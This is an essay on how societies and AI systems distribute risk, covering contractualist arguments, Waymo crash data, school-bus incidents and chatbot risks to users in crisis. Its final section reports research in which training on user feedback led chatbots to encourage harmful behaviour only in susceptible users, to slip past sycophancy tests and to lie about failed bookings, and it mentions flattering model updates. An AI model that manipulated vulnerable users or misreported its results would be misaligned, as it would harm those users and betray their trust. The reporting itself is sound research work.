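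Most safety measures change people's chances of harm and don't pick out a victim. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) also uses such risks to argue that one person dying is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for a day. He first claims that one death is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. He then claims that it is better for all five million to run that risk than for all of them to have the headache.

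The argument relies on two ways of judging a policy, ex ante (by each person's prospects beforehand) and ex post (by what happens to people afterwards). The claim about headaches is attractive ex ante, because many people would take a one in a million risk of death to get rid of a day's headache. Someone who judged everything ex post could reject that claim and refuse to let five people die to spare the rest a headache. The claim about the single death is attractive ex post, because one death is fewer than five, but someone who judged everything ex ante could reject it, since none of the five million has a complaint nearly as strong as that of a person who is certain to die.

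*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante approach. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one leg permanently paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying | 1,000 |
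| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die | 1,000 |

Vaccine 1 is best when judged ex post, by how things turn out for each child, because at least one child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and death is a far greater loss than losing the use of a leg.

Vaccine 2 is best ex ante. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected well-being is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so every parent who cared only about their own child would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. If a child then dies, the government can tell the parents that it did what was best for their child on the evidence it had. It couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 identified children under Vaccine 3. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last, although Vaccines 2 and 3 have the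 same expected number of deaths.

Frick's defence explains how a society can accept activities that will certainly kill someone. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that a general refusal to add up benefits and harms across people would rule out all action, because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk.

The defence would also justify System A in the invented town if everyone there drove and walked in the same proportions. The defence fails if some people only walk, because A raises their risk and no one can tell an injured person in that group that A was in her interest.

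A pedestrian's risk is 1.8 per 1,000 higher under system A than under system B, while an occupant's is 0.3 per 1,000 higher under B than under A. The pedestrian's complaint against A is six times as strong as the occupant's complaint against B. If only the strongest ex ante complaint matters, the town should choose B, however many occupants there are.

The ex post approach favours A. Someone is seriously injured under either system, so the strongest complaints are equal. Scanlon lets the number of people harmed break such ties, and A has fewer serious injuries in total. Concern for actual victims works against the more vulnerable group here, because an injured occupant has lost as much as an injured pedestrian.

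The victims of a policy can be owed something even if the policy was in everyone's interest. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante approach can't explain why victims of risky but beneficial practices should receive compensation. Under this approach, if the government has justified Vaccine 2 to every parent, the parents of a child who dies seem to have no complaint left. Yet most people would think the government still owes them something. Prospects may be the right basis for choosing a policy without settling what society owes the people it harms.

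### Identified and statistical victims

An identified victim is a particular person whom decision-makers know to be in danger. A statistical victim is one of the people they expect to be harmed but cannot identify. Governments often spend far more than the value of a statistical life to rescue someone they can name.

Frick thinks there can be a good reason to save one person from certain death even when reducing many people's risks slightly would prevent more deaths on average. Suppose a miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 future miners, which would prevent two deaths on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because he has a much stronger claim to help than any one of the others, whose risk would fall by only two percentage points. With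 1,000 future miners, the money would prevent 20 deaths on average. Frick concedes that if the number is large enough, his theory goes too far and the total loss of life has to count as well.

Norcross doubts that it matters morally whether we know who the victim is. He compares two laws, each of which orders the execution of two people from the Texas electoral roll. Officials will draw the names the day after the first law passes, but for the second they drew them a few minutes before the vote. Norcross thinks neither law is better. He suggests that people feel more for a known victim, and that this is why they send so many donations for a sick child on television.

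This doesn't refute Frick's argument about the miner, which depends on how concentrated the risk is, not on whether anyone knows his name. But in a case from Rüger, knowing who is at risk does seem to decide whom we should save. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with minor but permanent disfigurement that reduces each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist should save her, because death is much worse than disfigurement.

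Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. On the ex ante approach, the villain should therefore shoot the person in the ordinary box, although the only change is that nobody can see who it is. With only 20 hostages, the figures would be 9.5 and 9.525, and the villain should shoot at the other boxes instead. Contractualists wanted to avoid this kind of trade, in which enough small harms outweigh a death.

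If ignorance about the victim makes a risk easier to justify, a company has a reason not to find out which of its users are most exposed. Frick has a partial answer, because he accepts such ignorance only when removing it would require spending more than anyone can justifiably be expected to spend. A company that could cheaply have learned who was at risk should therefore have to justify its decision as if it had known.

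Pedestrians fall between victims who can be named in advance and victims who could be anyone. Nobody can name the person whom a car will hit next year, but if a policy raises the risk to pedestrians, the extra victims will be on foot. The policy is against a pedestrian's interests before anyone is hit, as it would be if she were known to be the victim, but her complaint is weaker because her injury isn't certain.

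### Total well-being and the worst off

One can add up benefits and still give more weight to people who are badly off. Suppose one person has a well-being of 100 and another has 25, and a government can raise either the first to 121 or the second to 36.

| | Help the better-off person | Help the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting levels | 121 and 25 | 100 and 36 |
| Total | 146 | 136 |
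| Level of the worst off | 25 | 36 |
| Sum of square roots | 11 + 5 = 16 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

Suppose we can raise one person's well-being from 100 to 121 units or another's from 25 to 36, but not both. Helping the better-off person gives the higher total, since she would gain 21 units and the other person only 11. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person does best, we would help the worse-off person. Parfit later described a third approach, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though benefits to others still count. One way to express this is to add the square roots of the two people's levels, because each further unit then adds less at a higher level. Both options here give a sum of 16. If the better-off person could rise to 144, helping her would give 17 and helping the other person 16, so we would help her by this measure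 but still help the worse-off person under maximin.

The priority view makes it harder for small benefits to outweigh a grave harm but doesn't prevent it. If the person at 25 falls to zero, the sum of square roots drops by 5. Raising someone from 100 to 101 adds about 0.05, so it takes 101 such gains to outweigh the loss. With a simple total, it would take 26. A formula that gave more weight to the worst off would require more gains, but some number would still be enough unless it treated the loss as infinitely bad.

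John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He thought they should pay most attention to the worst position they might end up in, because they could not estimate their chances, would gain little from gambling for more than a satisfactory minimum, and might face an intolerable life if they lost. They would also have to be able to keep to the agreement if they turned out to be the worst off.

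The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin lets a tiny risk override everything else. He imagined a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but has to fly there. Dying in a plane crash is worse than keeping the bad job, so someone following maximin would stay in New York however unlikely a crash was. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and therefore choose the society with the highest average well-being.

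Rawls meant maximin for the main institutions of society, and Parfit notes that Rawls would not apply it to individuals. The example of the flight is therefore not an objection to Rawls, but this limit also makes it harder to use him in support of a particular safety target. His reasons for maximin seem weak for road safety, where planners can estimate the probabilities fairly well. They are stronger for the worst risks from frontier AI, where the probabilities are mostly guesses and the outcome could be intolerable.

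Applying maximin to people's prospects instead of outcomes would let the New Yorker fly, because the job improves his prospects overall. But it would still be extreme, because it would put reducing the most exposed person's yearly risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1.99 in 10,000 ahead of preventing thousands of deaths among people at lower risk. A limit on individual risk avoids this, since that person has no absolute priority once her risk is below the limit.

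In his reply to Taurek, Parfit suggests that concern for the worst off may explain why people resist adding up smaller harms to different people. In most examples, such as a death against headaches, the person who faces the gravest harm would also be the worst off. Parfit separates the size of the harm from how badly off the person would be by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or save many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone who isn't helped will end up with both conditions. Someone who would help the many in this case doesn't believe that preventing one grave harm always comes before preventing any number of much smaller ones.

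Parfit adds that to decide who is worst off, we have to consider whole lives, including past suffering. This makes it harder to justify protecting a group such as pedestrians by giving priority to the worst off. A pedestrian has a higher risk of injury, but she may be healthier, richer and happier than the drivers around her. And if the town considers only how people fare after a crash, an injured driver may be just as badly off as an injured pedestrian. The case for protecting pedestrians as a group therefore depends mainly on the extra risk they bear for other people's benefit, which is closer to Hansson's argument about fair exchanges of risk.

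### Caution on someone else's behalf

People also differ in how much risk they want to take for themselves, which creates a problem for anyone who has to decide for them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people who both think a popular restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and who agree they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. One tries for the popular restaurant and the other books the mediocre one. An AI agent, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision, couldn't tell which choice each of them would want if it knew only their tastes and the odds.

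The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that anyone who doesn't know another person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For a group, she would follow its most cautious reasonable member. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken. He needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

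Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also deprive people of gains. A financial adviser who invests more cautiously than her client would like reduces his chance of losing money but also his chance of a large gain. The client can reasonably complain, because the money he might have gained is worth as much to him as the money he might have lost. Anyone who assumes that losses matter more than missed gains has already assumed the strong aversion to risk that the rule was supposed to justify.

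This objection is convincing about money, but less so about seat belts, because dying in a crash is far worse than arriving a few minutes late. The rule seems most reasonable where the possible loss is grave and permanent and caution requires little sacrifice. Even then, an agent has to know which loss to be cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who hates being late and whose autonomous car therefore drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit, endangering everyone on the road to avoid making her late.

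The case for caution also weakens when an agent makes many small decisions for the same person. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss, but fewer would refuse a hundred. The average gain is $125 a toss, and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is only about 7 per cent. An agent that refused each toss separately would make its user forgo $12,500 on average. When the possible loss is death, however, repetition strengthens the case for caution, because even a small risk adds up and no number of earlier wins compensates for dying.

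## Driverless cars and the people outside them

Driverless cars pose a risk to people who never chose to ride in them, and the cars' software affects how large that risk is. Waymo offers driverless taxi rides in more than ten American cities. Its cars have driven far enough for researchers to check whether a car that is safer on average is also safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

The three positions would set different targets for such cars. Under Vision Zero, the target would be no deaths or serious injuries, and designers would limit the cars to 30 km/h wherever they could hit a pedestrian. Under cost-benefit analysis, a regulator would approve the cars once their total benefits exceeded their total costs, regardless of who was harmed. A regulator who limited individual risk would estimate the yearly risk to someone who walks or cycles among the cars every day, and would refuse approval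 if that risk was too high.

A car that made everyone much safer might be acceptable on all three views, at least as a step towards zero. The disagreement matters when a car protects its passengers but not nearby pedestrians.

### How software moves risk between road users

Much of the early writing on the ethics of driverless cars was about emergencies in which the car must hit one person or another. Goodall argues for looking instead at how cars manage risk in ordinary driving. In his example, a car keeps away from a truck on one side, which puts the people in a small car on its other side at slightly more risk, even though nobody is about to crash.

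A car that overtakes a cyclist makes a similar choice. Passing closer to her keeps the car farther from oncoming traffic, which makes its passengers safer but puts her at greater risk. Suppose that passing 20 centimetres closer adds 1 in 10 million to the chance of injuring her. No cyclist would notice the added risk, but a fleet that passed a million cyclists a day would injure about 36 more of them a year.

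The software also has to classify the objects in its camera images. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an object that has a 60 per cent chance of being road and a 40 per cent chance of being a dog. Software that always picks the more likely answer will treat it as road. But if missing a dog is twice as bad as mistaking road for a dog, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for "road" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "dog", so the software should choose "dog". A higher penalty for missing pedestrians protects them in the same way, but the car will brake more often when nothing is there, which could get it hit from behind.

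Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, published in its final form in 2023, makes such trade-offs explicit. For each path the car could take, it predicts where nearby road users might go and calculates the probability of hitting each one. It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, using factors such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It multiplies the probability by the harm to get a risk for every road user, including the car's own passengers.

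Mass strongly affects these estimates. If a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 km/h hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian and the two move on together, her speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by only 1 km/h. The collision is very dangerous for her but hardly dangerous for the passengers, so a planner that counted only the passengers' risk would give little weight to avoiding it.

The planner compares paths using a weighted sum of several measures, including the total risk to everyone, how unequal the risks are, and how badly the worst-off road user would fare, which is a form of maximin. It also accounts for who is responsible for the danger, and avoids paths above a maximum acceptable risk where it can. The invented example below leaves out responsibility and the maximum. A car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches, and the risks are in units of one in a hundred million.

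| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 2 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 6 | 4 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Total risk | 8 | 10 |
| Differences between each pair, added up | 10 | 4 |
| Highest individual risk | 6 | 4 |

A planner that minimised total risk would pass close to the cyclist, while one that minimised inequality or the highest individual risk would pass wide. If inequality and the highest risk have equal weight, the car will pass wide unless total risk has more than two thirds of the overall weight. Engineers who set that weight are deciding how much danger a cyclist should bear for other people's safety. Their choice also affects the oncoming driver, whose risk is four times as high when the car passes wide.

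Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Simulations can show how a planner distributes the risks it has estimated, but it takes real driving to find out whether the estimates are right and whether fewer cyclists get hurt.

### Whether the gains reach pedestrians and cyclists

The longest record comes from Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

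| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Anyone | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

By this measure, pedestrians and cyclists gained more than the average road user. They were involved in 9 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 15 per cent of the injury crashes human drivers would have had. An earlier study by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. The advantage has lasted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. The smallest reduction, 48 per cent, was in rear-end crashes.

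Waymo built the human baseline from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, leaving out freeways and counting only passenger vehicles. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so it gave more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. It also raised the baseline's count of injury crashes, because a national study had estimated that drivers don't report 32 per cent of them to the police.

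This last adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the expected number of crashes would fall from 93 to about 63 for pedestrians and from 65 to about 44 for cyclists, but both would still be far above Waymo's 7 and 9.

Waymo has an interest in the result because it is assessing its own product. But it uses crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculation.

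*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar overall benefit but provided much less evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. It compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving. The researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably or possibly have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

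Only one of these crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected for human drivers. Three involved a cyclist, when human drivers would have had two or three. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than the human rate, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree about cyclists. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas. Around San Francisco, for example, Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figures also covered Oakland and other nearby areas, where cyclists may be less common. The study also included crashes without injuries, and companies have to report even very minor contact with a cyclist. Both choices could make Waymo look worse than it is. Still, the evidence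 so far for a large gain for cyclists comes from the company's own analysis.

Teoh and colleagues also considered who had caused each crash, this time for all the companies that run highly automated cars. They judged the automated vehicle to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 23 of 159 crashes, including three of the five with cyclists. Five crashes are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to look at cyclists separately, since a car that rarely causes crashes overall may cause them more often with cyclists.

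Average safety for all road users can also improve without anyone outside the car becoming safer, because driverless taxis often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the car was empty in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those with driverless cars and 66 per cent of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was injured in 44 per cent. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

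Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags work whether or not anyone is inside. The separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists are better evidence than the overall average, because the people hurt in those crashes are mostly outside the car, and having fewer passengers inside does not reduce their injuries.

Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to compare separately. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and some of those would not have killed a pedestrian. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, but it doesn't break this figure down by type of road user. Many of the injuries counted in the pedestrian and cyclist figures may have been minor.

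Waymo also does not report results for children or older people separately from other pedestrians. A large average gain for pedestrians could hide a much smaller one for children, who are harder to see behind parked cars and more likely to run into the road.

The evidence also covers only one company, because Waymo's competitors don't publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Two of the industry's best-known failures involved pedestrians. An Uber test vehicle killed one in 2018, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise dragged another after a different vehicle had knocked her into its path. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale. But he warned that current data collection wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

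These comparisons are all per mile driven, so they don't measure any individual pedestrian's risk. By Waymo's figures, its cars are about a thirteenth as likely per mile as human drivers to be in a crash that injures a pedestrian. A Waymo ride lowers the risk to pedestrians when it replaces a trip with a human driver, but may slightly raise it when it replaces a walk or a bus journey.

### Children near schools

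On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, and a crossing guard was nearby. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had only minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened investigations.

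A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph keeps only about an eighth of its kinetic energy, so the braking may well have spared the child a serious injury. Before braking, the car was travelling at about 27 km/h, within the Vision Zero limit for streets where cars and pedestrians can collide, but a careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might have gone more slowly. A comparison of how quickly the car and a human driver could react would leave out this earlier choice of speed.

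In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on. Texas officials cited in Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) said Waymo's cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the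 bus. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, a similar incident involved a bus on a route for children with special needs.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Waymo had told the regulator that it finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after that date, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will now examine whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

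Injury statistics leave out a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so they could improve while the risk to these children increased. The behaviour of the other vehicles in Austin suggests that human drivers may pass school buses just as often. However, software can concentrate the risk on particular children. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but if every car in a fleet misreads the same bus stop, the children who use it face the danger every morning.

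A cost-benefit analyst might accept this risk if it was small compared with the injuries the cars prevent elsewhere. On the Vision Zero view, a designer should fix the problem before a child is hurt, and not just blame the remote assistant, because people who answer such questions all day will sometimes get one wrong. The car could have waited until the bus withdrew its stop arms, which would have caused a short delay.

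Other people on foot may also have been at risk. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November 2026 over two further faults. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, where road workers may be present, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

### What official standards require

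In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry recommended that regulators approve automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving, a standard called a positive risk balance. Both systems in the invented town would meet this standard, even though System A puts pedestrians at greater risk.

The German commission, though, put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. It also said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. That rule is about accidents that the car can no longer avoid, so a slightly higher everyday risk to pedestrians might not count as sacrificing anyone.

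For such accidents, the commission also prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age. A car therefore may not be programmed to hit an adult to spare a child. It may still slow down outside a school, because that protects children before a choice of victim arises.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a stricter standard, under which no category of road user should be at greater risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Only System B would meet it.

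The group also called on designers to redress inequalities in vulnerability. A car might have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users, and it should adapt to them so that they don't have to adapt to it. This is a much stronger requirement than leaving nobody worse off. If "the same level of protection" means equal risk, even System B would fall short, because pedestrians would still face twice the occupants' risk.

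Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. Neither aim refers to particular groups. The Department for Transport proposed more specific protection in its June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). One of its ten draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should improve safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Another is that they should behave safely around those most at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

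The word "disproportionate" weakens this protection. The department says that better overall safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, yet the draft principle appears to allow some increase in a group's risk. System A would probably fail, because it raises the pedestrians' risk by half while reducing the occupants' by more than 60 per cent. But the British principle might allow a system that raised the pedestrians' risk by 5 per cent and halved everyone else's, which the European expert group's rule would exclude.

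A numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, would make the principle clearer. The department considered one but decided against it, mainly because companies would need a great deal of evidence to show that they had met it, and British trials are too small to provide that evidence in the short to medium term. A benchmark would also be hard to choose, since safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems with their collision data. Moreover, collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the decision to approve them. The draft principles instead describe behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards.

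The American evidence supports the department's reasoning about approval. Even over 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues found only four crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. The reasoning is less convincing for the years after approval, when the government must monitor the vehicles and publish a report every year. Once British fleets have driven far enough, the government could set a maximum rate for each group. Without that maximum, a minister who learned that cyclists were at greater risk would still have to decide whether the increase was disproportionate, with a fleet already on the road and companies keen to expand it.

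The British standard is also more demanding than a positive risk balance because it compares cars with a careful and competent driver. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted, so its figures don't show how the cars compare with such a driver. A car could be much safer than the average driver and still be worse than a sober, attentive one at noticing a child between parked cars.

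The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the department had said it would then publish a summary of the responses. The wording about disproportionate risk could change before the government issues its final version.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The British government doesn't propose a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, partly because a higher one would probably delay the cars and their expected safety benefits. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated the harm such delays might cause. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

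Nobody could know how quickly the cars would improve or how many people would use them, so Kalra and Groves tested the policies under many combinations of assumptions. Allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved over half a million more American lives by 2070. Early cars save some lives at once and can speed up later improvements, because companies learn from real driving. Waymo cites this study to explain why it doesn't wait until its technology is perfect.

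The argument assumes that the cars are safer at the start and that they keep improving. A series of early deaths could also turn the public against the cars and delay the later benefits. Even if these assumptions hold, the calculation includes only total deaths, so the result is the same whether or not the people killed belong to the same group as the people saved.

Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 of them car occupants and 30 pedestrians. An early driverless fleet would reduce the total to 90, of whom 54 would be occupants and 36 pedestrians. Ten years later, a much better model would reduce deaths to 7 occupants and 3 pedestrians a year. If the city allows the early fleet instead of waiting for the better model, 160 fewer occupants and 60 more pedestrians will die over the ten years. The early fleet would save 100 lives overall, but pedestrians would be right to ask why more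 of them should die to make people in cars safer.

The answer may be different if developing the better model depends on experience with the early one. Suppose the better model would take 15 years to develop without the early fleet, instead of ten. In the last five of those years, a city that had waited would lose 30 pedestrians a year instead of 3, or 135 more in total. The early fleet would then lead to 60 more pedestrian deaths but prevent 135. Pedestrians as a group would benefit as long as the early fleet brought the better model forward by more than about two years and three months.

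Some pedestrians could still be worse off. Someone who expects to walk in the city for all 15 years has a lower overall risk of death with the early fleet, so she can expect to benefit from the policy. But an 85-year-old may live through only the early, more dangerous years. He is also more likely than a younger person to die if a car hits him, so the pedestrians at greatest risk early on may also be the least likely to live long enough to benefit.

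In practice, the city could limit the early cars' speed where people walk, or allow them at first only on roads with few pedestrians, instead of allowing them everywhere or banning them for ten years. Passengers would have slower or less useful journeys, and the company would learn less about driving near pedestrians, but the cars might still save most of the occupants they would have saved without these limits.

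If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians and cyclists have shared fully in the safety gains from its cars, and keeping similar cars off the road would probably leave both groups less safe. But Waymo's record doesn't show that a new company's cars are safe. A regulator should ask the new company for evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, as well as evidence of lower total harm, before accepting the argument against delaying its cars.

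## Chatbots, children and users in a mental health crisis

A chatbot's risks fall mainly on its own users, whereas a driverless car also endangers people outside it. The small share of users who face the greatest risks from a chatbot may also have the most to gain, since someone who is desperate at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. A safety target that protected these users by cutting them off from the chatbot could leave them worse off.

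### From a small percentage to more than a million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The table applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder reported at the time, and to one billion, which ChatGPT has since passed according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

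| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column uses the shares from October 2025, which may have changed since. The rows can't be added up, because one person can show several signs.

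OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are at risk, and a detector finds 80 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly, and miss 200. The total flagged, 1,799, is nearly twice the number actually at risk.

These figures measure who is talking to ChatGPT, not how many people it harms. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* similarly says that nobody should be surprised that some users die by suicide at this scale.

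By the same arithmetic, if using the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by just 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year. Neither change would be visible in news reports, which cover deaths that followed long conversations with a chatbot but rarely cover people who talked to one and are still alive.

### Models that learn whom to mislead

A chatbot could also treat vulnerable users worse than others because of how its developer trained it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. A second model played the users and rated the replies, and training reinforced the replies it rated well.

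When every simulated user approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users susceptible, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, and described the rest as independent people who preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and to behave properly with everyone else. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

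An invented example shows why training rewards this. Suppose 60 per cent of all users approve of good advice, and suppose 90 per cent of susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement but only 10 per cent of the others do.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 60% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2 per cent | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 60 = 60.6% |

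Targeting the susceptible users raises the score by only 0.6 percentage points, but the result is still the highest score, so training that maximizes the score will tend to produce this behavior.

With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them), so these tests missed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data barely helped, even when they made up three quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in the therapy setting. In a setting where the chatbot booked tickets, the same filter stopped it lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

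Williams and colleagues used simulated users and small models, and acknowledge that they ran no experiments with real people. Their result depends on whether some real users reward replies that are bad for them, and there is now some evidence that they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions, for instance by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

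OpenAI has had a milder version of the problem in a real product. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and later wrote that an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. There is no evidence that the updated model singled out vulnerable people, but flattery is probably more dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality than to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

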